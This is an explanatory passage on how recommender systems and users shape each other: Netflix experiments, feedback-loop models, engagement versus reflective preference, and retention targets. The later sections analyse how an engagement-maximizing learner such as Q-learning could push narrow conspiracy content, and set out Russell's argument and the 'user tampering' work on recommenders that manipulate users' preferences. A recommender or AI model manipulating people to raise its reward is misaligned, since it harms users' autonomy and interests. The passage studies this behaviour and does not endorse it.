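Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model in which a recommender suggests hits when it can't predict what else a person would like. As it gets better at using limited data, it can match more people with moderately popular titles. The least popular titles still provide too little data for this, and too few people like them best.

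This fits the Alibaba experiment, in which a recommender without personal data concentrated on far fewer products, and the simulations in which Netflix's older method favored hits. In this experiment, individual variety also seems to have grown slightly, since the number of different titles per person rose by 1.2% while total plays rose by 0.62%. Lower concentration across all users doesn't guarantee this, because people could each stick to a different narrow genre.

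The updates also increased hours watched by 0.37% and days with at least one play by 0.21%. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.37% is about 13 extra minutes over the 60 days. But people watched nearly 97 billion hours of Netflix in the first half of 2026, and 0.37% of that is about 360 million hours. The experiment recorded only what people did on Netflix, so some of the extra time may have come from rival services.

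Aridor and colleagues also cite the usual estimate that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix. Like the 45 kettle sales in the earlier example, this figure measures how much viewing comes through recommendations, not how much would disappear without them. Without a recommendation, a subscriber might search for the same series or choose another.

People found more titles that suited them after the updates. They gave 0.57% more positive ratings, and the number of titles they watched for at least half an hour (or in full, if shorter) rose by 1.3%. However, the share of titles that got a positive rating fell slightly. One likely reason is that the updates led people to play more titles, and people tend to enjoy their later choices less than their first ones.

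### What these experiments leave open about taste

Suppose Netflix recommends a baking show to someone who has never watched one, and the person then watches five more. They may have acquired a taste for baking shows, they may have always liked this kind of program without knowing that Netflix had it, or they may be watching more baking shows because the recommender now suggests them. While the recommender is running, the viewing record would look the same in all three cases.

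Netflix's choice model lets tastes change, but it doesn't settle whether recommendations change them. The model recalculates A_i from everything the user has watched, so watching a baking show today changes tomorrow's prediction. That update could reflect a new taste or better information about an old one. Random variation in recommendations could help separate the two, because it leads otherwise similar people to watch different things. But the researchers focused more on predicting how choices develop than on measuring how much one choice causes the next, and they report no estimate of a lasting change in taste.

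The second Netflix experiment ran for two months, but it doesn't show whether users' tastes changed either. The increases in viewing held steady or grew from week to week, but Netflix kept releasing updates to one group during the test, so the gap could have grown even if everyone's tastes stayed the same. Giving both groups the same recommender afterward wouldn't be enough to settle the question, because it would have learned from two months of different viewing.

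The ratings in the Netflix experiment are weak evidence about lasting taste, because each person rated titles they had chosen to watch, and the updates changed those choices. Neither this experiment nor the song-pricing experiments tested lasting taste directly. Such a test would have both groups watch and rate the same unfamiliar baking show months after the different recommendations had stopped.

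## How users and retrained recommenders change each other

Most of the experiments on viewing and purchases compared two recommenders over a fixed period, from one day at Alibaba to about two months at Netflix. Small effects can build up over longer periods, because users' choices become the data the recommender uses to select later items.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a music service predicts that a listener, Clara, slightly prefers slow songs. It puts a slow playlist at the top of her home page, and she plays it. That night the service retrains its model on the day's plays, and the next day the new model predicts more confidently that she likes slow songs. Hearing the playlist may also have made Clara enjoy slow songs a little more than she did before.

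Clara might have played a fast playlist just as happily, but the service didn't show her one, so its data contain no sign of this. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this problem exposure bias. When a user has never played an item, they may dislike it, or they may never have seen it. A model that treats the missing plays as dislike will show Clara even fewer fast songs, and her feed will narrow although her taste is the same as before. (A displayed score can distort the system's estimate further, since users' ratings move toward it.)

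### Two users who start almost alike

A simple rule for taste is that it moves a fixed fraction h of the way toward each item a person consumes:

new taste = old taste + h × (item − old taste)

Suppose taste is the tempo a person likes best, on a scale from 0 (very slow) to 100 (very fast), and h is 0.1. The service has a slow playlist at 20 and a fast one at 80, and it recommends whichever is closer to the listener's taste. Clara starts at 49 and another listener, David, starts at 51, so Clara gets the slow playlist and David gets the fast one. Each plays the recommended playlist once a day.

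| Days | Clara | David | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 51 | 2 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 37.1 | 62.9 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 30.1 | 69.9 | 39.8 |
| 20 | 23.5 | 76.5 | 52.9 |

The gap between two listeners follows a rule of its own:

new gap = (1 − h) × old gap + h × (distance between the items they consumed)

Under this rule, people drift apart only if they consume different things. If Clara had started at 41 and David at 43, both would have got the slow playlist, and after 20 days the gap between them would have shrunk from 2 points to about 0.2. But both would prefer music 18 to 20 points slower than before. A researcher who checked only whether users were growing apart would miss this change.

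A larger catalog can also prevent the split. If the service adds a medium playlist at 50, Clara, who starts at 49, and David, who starts at 51, both get it, and their tastes hardly move.

The split can happen even if Clara and David start with the same taste. Suppose both start at exactly 50, but a few chance clicks lead the service to place Clara at 49 and David at 51. It recommends different playlists, their tastes follow, and after 10 days Clara is at about 30 and David at about 70. Anyone who tests the service's predictions at that point will find that Clara does prefer slow music, even though the service was wrong about her at the start.

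Nobody knows how large h is for real listeners, and it could be zero. Clara's record would show 20 plays of the slow playlist whether or not h is zero. People may also tend to return to a settled taste. If Clara's settled taste pulls her back toward 49 each day as strongly as the playlist pulls her toward 20, she ends up halfway between, at 34.5, and David similarly ends up at 65.5. Both would go back to where they started once the recommendations stopped, so the shift in their preferences would not last.

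### When tastes run to extremes

Clara's taste can't move past the slow playlist. For tastes to run to extremes, a model needs liking that feeds on itself.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, follow a user's interest in one item that the system keeps showing. Positive numbers stand for interest and negative ones for dislike. In their simplest version, each showing changes the interest m like this:

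new m = (1 + g) × m + b

If g is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/g. The playlist rule has g = −0.1, so Clara's taste settles at 20. If g is positive, interest grows without limit in either the positive or negative direction, unless it starts exactly at −b/g. With g = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 becomes 6.7 after 20 showings, and an interest of −1 becomes −6.7. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, an interest of 1 means a 73% chance of a click, 6.7 means 99.9%, and −6.7 means 0.1%.

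Jiang and colleagues also prove that when changes in interest involve chance, interest moves permanently to one extreme if no single step is too large and each step, on average, strengthens strong interest or strong dislike by at least a fixed amount. A weaker theorem needs much milder conditions, but it also covers harmless cases, such as a listener whose interest nearly always stays close to zero until a very rare series of chance changes moves it far away.

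In these results, interest in an item grows as long as the item keeps appearing, and the recommender affects how fast. The simulated system showed five of 100 items at a time. Systems that aimed for clicks soon showed little except the five items whose appeal grew fastest. Interests grew fastest when the system knew them perfectly, more slowly when it had to learn them from clicks, and slowest when recommendations were random. Adding slight random variation to a perfectly informed system made interests grow even faster, because it helped the system find items with faster-growing appeal. A steady supply of new items stopped the growth for systems that kept exploring, but not for those that already knew what to pick.

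Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, so in their model, whether a user likes one song doesn't help predict whether they will like similar songs. Real recommenders depend on these similarities. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) therefore study matrix factorization, which represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and scores an item by how well its list matches the user's. They assume that users react a little more strongly than the system predicts, both to items they like and to items they don't.

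Suppose the system's score for a song implies a 62% chance that the user likes it. For a moderately sensitive user in this model, the true chance is 79%. If the system retrains on this song alone until it predicts 79%, the true chance will have risen to 85%. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the system's estimates could stop changing only for a user with no preferences at all. The estimate of any preference, however slight, keeps growing. In their simulations, users who leaned toward a rare kind of content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalog.

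In these equations, the system's estimate changes on average only because of the assumed gap between the user's reaction and the prediction.

A test on real Facebook users shows how hard it is to confirm such a model. Over three weeks, Kalimeris and colleagues cut the scores of videos with borderline nudity by 90% for about 37,000 people whose feeds had contained many of them. These people liked, commented on and otherwise interacted with videos up to 2% more than a similar group did. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary for Facebook's website, describes this as a better experience for users. The result isn't evidence that the feed had increased their taste for such videos, because if it had, ranking the videos lower should have made the feed less appealing. The system may have overestimated their interest, or people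 may watch such videos but hesitate to like them in public.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. They represent tastes and items as arrows of equal length. An angle of 0° between a taste and an item is a perfect match, 90° is indifference and 180° is complete dislike. When the system shows the same item again and again, their proof implies that each showing changes the angle as follows:

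tan(new angle) = tan(old angle) / (1 + η)

Here η sets how easily taste changes. Suppose η is 0.1 and two listeners are almost indifferent to a song, one at 89° and the other at 91°.

| Times played | First listener | Second listener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89° | 91° |
| 20 | 83° | 97° |
| 40 | 52° | 128° |
| 60 | 11° | 169° |

The two listeners heard exactly the same song, but one has come to love it and the other to hate it. Under the playlist rule, hearing the same music always brought listeners closer together, because everyone moved toward whatever they heard. Here, the listener who slightly dislikes the song moves away from it. A prediction that recommendations will polarize users therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how people react to content they dislike.

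In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender can maximize liking by repeating any item the user mildly likes. The user will come to like it more, even if nobody designed the system to plan for this. The tastes of users who get the same item gradually converge, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They also show that a random mix of items on different sides of a person's taste can keep that taste nearly unchanged, if the catalog is varied and people become harder to influence over time.

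Boredom can counter the effects described by all of these models. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users soon tire of very similar recommendations, which would make g negative. Users can also ignore what a system offers. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulates people with fixed preferences who choose among recommendations according to how much they value each item. Extreme content appeals to only a few of them, so most ignore it and the system can learn to show it less.

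### What retraining does to variety

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated the feedback loop between users and recommenders, using the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. They tested eight recommendation algorithms and retrained them monthly for two simulated years. At each choice, a simulated user followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the user chose from a mix of popular items, past favorites and a few unfamiliar ones.

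Barlacchi and colleagues measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person has consumed every item in their history equally often and close to 1 if a few items out of many account for nearly all of their consumption. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had clearly more varied histories, while the difference on Amazon was small. Within each simulation, however, variety fell over the months. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume, however much they rely on recommendations.

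That conclusion goes too far, because variety also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed any recommendations. The simulated users' habit of returning to past favorites may explain the decline. The measure may also contribute if, as its definition suggests, it covers a person's whole history to date. For example, if half of someone's purchases are coffee and the other half are always something new, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 after 4 purchases to 0.45 after 40, though the person's habits haven't changed.

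Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence about the effects of recommendations. On the Amazon data, more adoption usually concentrated sales on fewer products. With the most extreme algorithm, the Gini coefficient for total sales rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Raising adoption from 20% to 80% under that algorithm increased purchases of coffee by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Customers' purchases also became more alike, and the overlap between them more than doubled under three of the algorithms.

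On Last.fm, concentration and overlap changed much less, and one algorithm sent more listeners to lesser-known artists. Netflix's updates also moved viewing away from the biggest hits. Whether retraining favors hits therefore seems to depend on the algorithm and the catalog.

### Popularity without personalization

An item can become more popular because it is already popular, even when everyone sees the same page. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, an online experiment in which 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard before. Some participants saw only the songs, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each one. The researchers split those who saw the counts into separate groups, each with its own counts starting from zero, so the same songs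 competed afresh in each group.

Stronger social influence made hits bigger and harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

A simple model shows how both effects can arise together. Two equally good songs, A and B, start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first new listener is equally likely to download either song. If they download A, it has two of the three downloads and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one. The probability that A gets both of the first two new downloads is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B also has a 1/3 chance of getting both, and there is a 1/3 chance that each song gets one.

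This pattern continues, so after 1,000 listeners every possible split is equally likely. In about one market in five, one of these equally good songs gets more than 90% of the downloads. If listeners ignored the counts, each song would almost always finish close to 50%.

The Music Lab experiment doesn't show that anyone's taste changed, because a high download count may only persuade people to try a song. But a recommender that learns from downloads could treat a song's early luck as evidence of quality and recommend it to even more people.

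### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment on the feedback loop between users and the recommender at one of China's largest short-video platforms. For eight days in the spring of 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users until each had received one reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

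During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher among users with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. The effect on total use fell to about 1% for the next six weeks and then disappeared. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

One reminder is a tiny part of a feed of about 400 videos a day. According to the researchers, the system had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it received too few responses to correct its predictions. The boost showed them such a video, and their reactions supplied new data. After retraining, the system recommended more of the other videos that fans of celebrity videos tend to watch. Game videos rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, while videos about books fell from 1.26% to about 1.23%. These changes lasted after the boost ended.

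To separate what the system did from how users responded, the researchers used a simple identity:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play

During the campaign, the number of game videos recommended rose by 7.3% and the number played rose by 10.0%. The share of recommended game videos that users played therefore rose by about 2.5% (1.100 / 1.073 ≈ 1.025). Most of the increase in plays came from users being shown more game videos, partly because the system favored those videos and partly because people who stay longer see more of everything.

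Recommendations tended to increase more for categories that had appeared more often alongside celebrity videos in users' earlier feeds, which fits the idea that the system had learned from those feeds. The changes in users' responses are harder to interpret. Users played a larger share of their recommendations in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity videos. The researchers think the system had become better at choosing individual videos within each category. They can't fully rule out that people had instead grown fonder of the app in general, but viewing of live streams, which this recommender doesn't select, stayed the same.

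The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the system's information changed than that users' preferences did. As at Netflix, a direct test of preferences would require showing both groups the same videos afterward.

Even the explanation based on learning has weak points. In the study, 18.5% of users with the boost saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference in late-night use, people who saw one only because of the boost used the app about 93% more at night than they otherwise would have, which is a surprisingly large effect for a clip of less than 30 seconds. The researchers also report that recommendations of celebrity videos rose most for users who had previously received a moderate number of them. Their theory predicts this pattern, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

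## Where engagement departs from what users want on reflection

A system that maximizes use can serve people badly even if it never changes their tastes. People sometimes keep watching for longer than they would have liked, and a company that measures watch time counts those extra minutes the same as the ones they enjoyed.

### One user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a party where a guest absentmindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be the right choice.

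Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a deliberate self, which looks ahead. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app. After each item, the impulsive self continues to the next one with probability p, and the deliberate self can choose to leave only if the impulsive self doesn't continue. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

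Let v be the average benefit of an item while the deliberate self is still interested, w the value of whatever else the user could do with that time, and q the probability, after each item, that the interest continues. The averages for one session are then

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − w)/(1 − q) − w × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wants. The second covers the items viewed after the interest has run out, which bring no benefit but still take time.

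Suppose v is 1.5, w is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants 10 videos on average. The table compares the effects of making the feed more moreish with those of finding videos that hold the user's real interest for longer.

| Feed | p | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
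| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Calm, with longer-lasting interest | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The most moreish feed holds the user's attention 50% longer than the calm one but leaves the user no better off than without the app. If it were any more moreish, the user's deliberate self would expect a loss and stay away. A company that kept making its feed more moreish would therefore see sessions grow steadily until the user suddenly quit. The last feed produces sessions as long as the most moreish feed's but gives the user a benefit of 7.5, so the company can't distinguish between these two feeds by session length alone.

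Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, because gripping videos may also be better. If v rises by 0.4 × p in this example, the net benefit increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. The benefit then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions are longest, at 18.6 videos.

The company in this model wants to make its users happy and fails only because it mistakes use for benefit, so the gap doesn't depend on greed. The size of the gap on a real platform depends on p, which has to be estimated separately. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that a person's actual preferences are those of their deliberate self, and not everyone will accept that.

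### A matcher that gains from mediocre matches

A dating site can lose a customer by finding them an excellent partner. Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, model this conflict by rating each match from 0 to 1. People with a terrible match give up on the site, and people with a perfect match no longer need it. In one version, the chance that someone with a match of quality u comes back is u × (1 − u), which is highest when u is 0.5. A site with no rivals that wanted as many returning customers as possible would therefore prefer matches half as good as a perfect one. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that in this version the site still provides at least 18% of the greatest possible total benefit, however many people use it.

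They then tested the idea with a game in which paid volunteers mined planets. Each planet paid a few cents per round, and the amounts varied around an average that players could learn only by staying for a while. In each of ten rounds, a player could stay on the same planet, ask for a new one, or go home and collect 6 cents for every remaining round. Staying represented continuing a relationship, asking for a new planet represented returning to the dating site, and going home represented giving up on the site. Six people played at a time, with 13 planets available.

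The fair algorithm assigned planets to maximize the players' total expected earnings, while the engagement-maximizing algorithm maximized the number of players who would ask for a new planet. Both used the average amount each planet would pay each player. The engagement-maximizing algorithm also had to predict how players would respond, so after each round it updated its estimate of how often they asked to move at each level of pay.

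Abeliuk and colleagues ran three versions of the game, with 113, 87 and 87 participants. Participants requested rematches at least 50% more often under the engagement-maximizing algorithm, but they earned more overall under the fair one, up to about twice as much. The difference was largest when most planets were poor and shrank as good planets became more common. Participants earned slightly less under the engagement-maximizing algorithm than they would have under random assignment.

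In the version with mostly poor planets, the algorithm paid an average of 6 cents a round, exactly what players could have received by going home. Nobody had given it that figure, and Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that it had learned from players' choices to keep rewards just high enough for them to continue. That is plausible, but the exact match occurred in only one version. Many players who had just earned less than 6 cents also asked for another planet instead of going home, so 6 cents was not a sharp limit. They seem to have continued partly because they hoped for a better planet.

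About the same number of players quit under both algorithms. A company that tracked only how many customers quit would not have noticed that one group was earning much less.

The conflict between engagement and what users want is especially strong in dating services, because a user who finds a partner no longer needs the service. The same is true of services for finding a job or an apartment. Someone who enjoys a video feed has a reason to come back, so a conflict in feeds has to be shown with separate evidence.

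### What users say about an engagement-ranked feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

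Readers rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. The algorithm's tweets expressed much more anger and made readers angrier, though also a little happier. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading them.

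In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the service with the engagement-ranked feed. Together, the results suggest that the algorithm increased use while giving users only slightly more of what they said they valued, and less of it where politics was concerned. But Milli and colleagues measured each feed at a single moment, and people who install a browser extension for a paid survey may not be typical users.

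The researchers also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each reader rated highest, out of the roughly twenty collected. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they say they want can therefore narrow what they see, although a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that readers would have welcomed.

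An experiment that changed people's feeds points the same way. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds they had built for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. The experiment ran for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. After the election, users of this last feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so the lower enjoyment wasn't offset by a clear increase in activity. However, the researchers built that feed to imitate a commercial one, and a large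 platform's own feed might do better.

### Use that people would rather avoid

These surveys show which posts people want but not how much time they want to spend on them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured this with about 2,000 American adults, who let an app record their phone use in 2020. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. It tested separately for habit, meaning that using an app today makes people use it more later, and for weak self-control, meaning that people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

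To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day for three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

To test for weak self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits that in most cases they couldn't immediately override. Using the limits was optional and earned no reward, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

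The two problems reinforce each other, because an extra half hour tonight also makes the apps harder to resist next week. When Allcott and colleagues combined both effects in an economic model, they estimated that people with perfect self-control would use these apps 48 minutes less per day, a reduction of 31%. They observed the 16% drop in their experiment, but the 31% figure also depends on the model's assumptions about how habits build up and fade.

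The effect of weak self-control varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, estimates the effect at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the opening survey, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The experiment didn't vary how posts or videos were ranked, so it can't show how much of the time a recommender adds is unwanted. If a new algorithm raises viewing by 1%, users might regret all of the extra viewing or none of it. The policy brief proposes to distinguish these cases by calling a feature merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in the future, and addictive if it makes them want to restrict that time. Both kinds of feature raise use, and Allcott and colleagues say more research on the difference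 would help lawmakers and courts.

### The case for trusting what people do

People can tell a survey what they want to watch without having to spend time watching it. Someone who asks for more documentaries in a survey, then picks a comedy after a hard day at work, may have been describing the person they would like to be. The comedy may also be the better choice that evening. A service that followed the survey would offer this person a documentary every night, and its designers would have little reason to think they knew better than the viewer.

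Engagement often goes together with enjoyment. Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, and the Netflix updates that raised viewing also brought more positive ratings. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalized rankings made shoppers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers did, though some gained much more than others. Activision relies on the same connection when it uses return and quit rates as signs of fun.

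People can also overuse something that is very good for them on balance. The policy brief estimates that weak self-control costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, while a single platform gives them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. The group paid to use the apps less reported better concentration, but no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

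Companies that disappoint their users should also lose them to rivals. Abeliuk and colleagues add competition to their model by assuming that customers are more likely to try another site after a worse match. With no rival, the site does best with matches of quality 0.5. The best quality for the site rises to about 0.71 if a customer who has left has a 10% chance of returning in each period, and to 0.90 if the chance is 1%. As the chance approaches zero, the site's interest coincides with the customer's. The mining game included no competing matcher, so this part of the argument is untested.

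The argument from competition is weakest for social networks, because people can't take their friends with them when they leave. The threat of leaving also gives users limited protection. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep opening the app as long as it is slightly better than not using it, so a company with no close rival can remove most of the app's benefit to users before anyone quits.

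The time limits are the best evidence against the claim that stated preferences are only aspirations. Participants set them voluntarily, kept them for weeks and gave up money for them. If an hour of scrolling is evidence of what people want, then so is setting a limit on scrolling, since both are behavior. Some people's choices therefore conflict, though this doesn't settle which choice was wiser.

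### Whether return visits are a better target

A company could try to narrow the gap by rewarding its recommender for bringing people back instead of for keeping them watching. Under the two-selves model, this should help somewhat, because the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. In the model's simplest form, though, the user returns to any feed with a positive net benefit, so return visits can't distinguish a benefit of 5 from a benefit of 1. Return visits are more informative if the user's alternatives vary from day to day, because the user then chooses a better feed over them on more days.

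Return visits are also an imperfect measure of what users want. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may come back out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives, and the experiment that paid people to reduce their use shows that habits can last for weeks. Optimizing for a longer-term target may even reward a system for changing the user. The Netflix study links higher retention to greater consumer welfare but makes no precise claims about welfare, because its data on choices fit several explanations with different implications for users.

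Recent company tests show that satisfaction and retention can rise together. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asked people how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. Meta trained a model on the survey answers, which raised that figure to 63.2%, and used its predictions to move videos up or down in the feed. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and retention improved. The earlier ranking had therefore missed videos that people liked more and engaged with more. But the survey asked only about interests, so it can't show whether people watched for longer than they would want on reflection, for example by staying up too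 late.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, compared three survey questions asked right after a video: how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like it, how well the video matched their interests, and whether it was worth their time. A model using only behavior and background data correctly predicted whether people would come back the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while the answers about interests and worth made no significant difference.

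This suggests that retention may be a poor proxy for value. If knowing whether a video was worth someone's time doesn't help predict whether they return, training a recommender on returns will do little to make it favor worthwhile videos. But the result is limited to one video and one day. Watching many worthwhile videos might still affect whether people stay for a year.

When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted intent to return in the live ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by just 0.03%, while reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. So the new target removed some videos that people disliked. They say their results don't establish any longer-run value for users.

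Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, has had similar success with retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranking method that favors images people are likely to save and come back to. In a test on 24 million users, it raised the number of active users by 0.1%, which would be about 500,000 people if the effect held for all of the more than 500 million who use that part of the service. In earlier experiments, Pinterest had deliberately made recommendations more varied, and clicks and saves fell by more than 1%. A team judged on clicks and saves would have dropped that change, regardless of its effect on users over a year. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a later Pinterest system that also learns from negative reactions later in a session. It improved both engagement and retention in long tests.

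The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests a stricter standard, under which a design is failing if meaningful numbers of users regret their time on the platform or report losing control of that time. Meta reports no results for regret or self-control in either of its accounts. A retention target could pass Meta's tests and still leave users regretting how long they spent on the platform.

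## Why maximizing engagement can reward changing the user

A recommender optimized for return visits has to account for users' future behavior, which its current selections can affect. Because some users are more active than others, a policy can raise total engagement either by serving people better as they are or by turning them into people who use the service more. An objective that counts only engagement rewards both.

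### A ten-day example

Suppose a user with broad tastes gives 0.6 units of engagement a day when a feed shows suitable items, but only 0.4 when it shows narrow content, such as a stream of videos about one conspiracy theory. Each day of narrow content also has a 50% chance of turning the person into a narrow user, who from then on gives 0.9 units a day when shown that content.

A myopic policy compares 0.6 with 0.4 and shows suitable items every day. A long-horizon policy also counts the days that follow. Over n days, the expected totals are

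suitable items = 0.6 × n

narrow content = 0.9 × n − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

The part in parentheses is what the policy loses compared with having a narrow user from the start.

| Days | Suitable items | Narrow content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 8.00 |

Pushing narrow content loses over one or two days, wins slightly over three, and earns a third more over ten. One day of it costs 0.2 units and has a 50% chance of adding 0.3 units to every later day. More generally, it pays when

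chance of change × extra engagement per later day × days left > engagement lost today

In the example, 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 is 0.3, which exceeds 0.2, so two remaining days are enough.

This calculation does not involve persuasion, and a program can find the better plan without any model of how people change. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each choice in each situation. After enough users, the estimate for narrow content will be higher, and the program will select it. Engineers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward d days ahead by γ^d, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A γ of 0 gives a myopic policy. If the example has no end date, narrow content becomes the better plan once γ exceeds about 0.57.

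The direction of the rewarded change depends on who uses the service most. If people with broad tastes were the heavier users, maximizing engagement would reward broadening everyone's tastes. The incentive exists whether or not the change is good for the user, and under the two-selves model, people can use a service more while getting less out of it.

### Why predictable users are worth more

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known version of this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms that maximize clicks will learn to manipulate people to make their clicks more predictable. The forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes his book *Human Compatible*, where he adds that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict.

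Suppose one person wants politics on half of all days and sports on the other half, unpredictably. A feed that shows one item a day can get a click at most half the time. Another person wants politics on nine days out of ten, so the same feed can get a click 90% of the time. Shifting the first person's preferences to match the second's would raise clicks even if the recommender did not improve.

Predictability is valuable only when the system can predict what someone will click on, since a person who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two more direct reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy. A platform may have more content for them, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild liking for several.

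Russell's claim that algorithms "will" learn this is stronger than his evidence. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that they already have, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He also said that social media companies hold the data that would settle the question and that outsiders can't access it.

### A recommender that learned to polarize its users

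*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) turns the argument into a definition and a simulation. The paper starts with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because of an interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics. Users' responses therefore depend on preferences that the system doesn't record but can change through its recommendations.

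This creates an indirect path from a recommendation to a reward:

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

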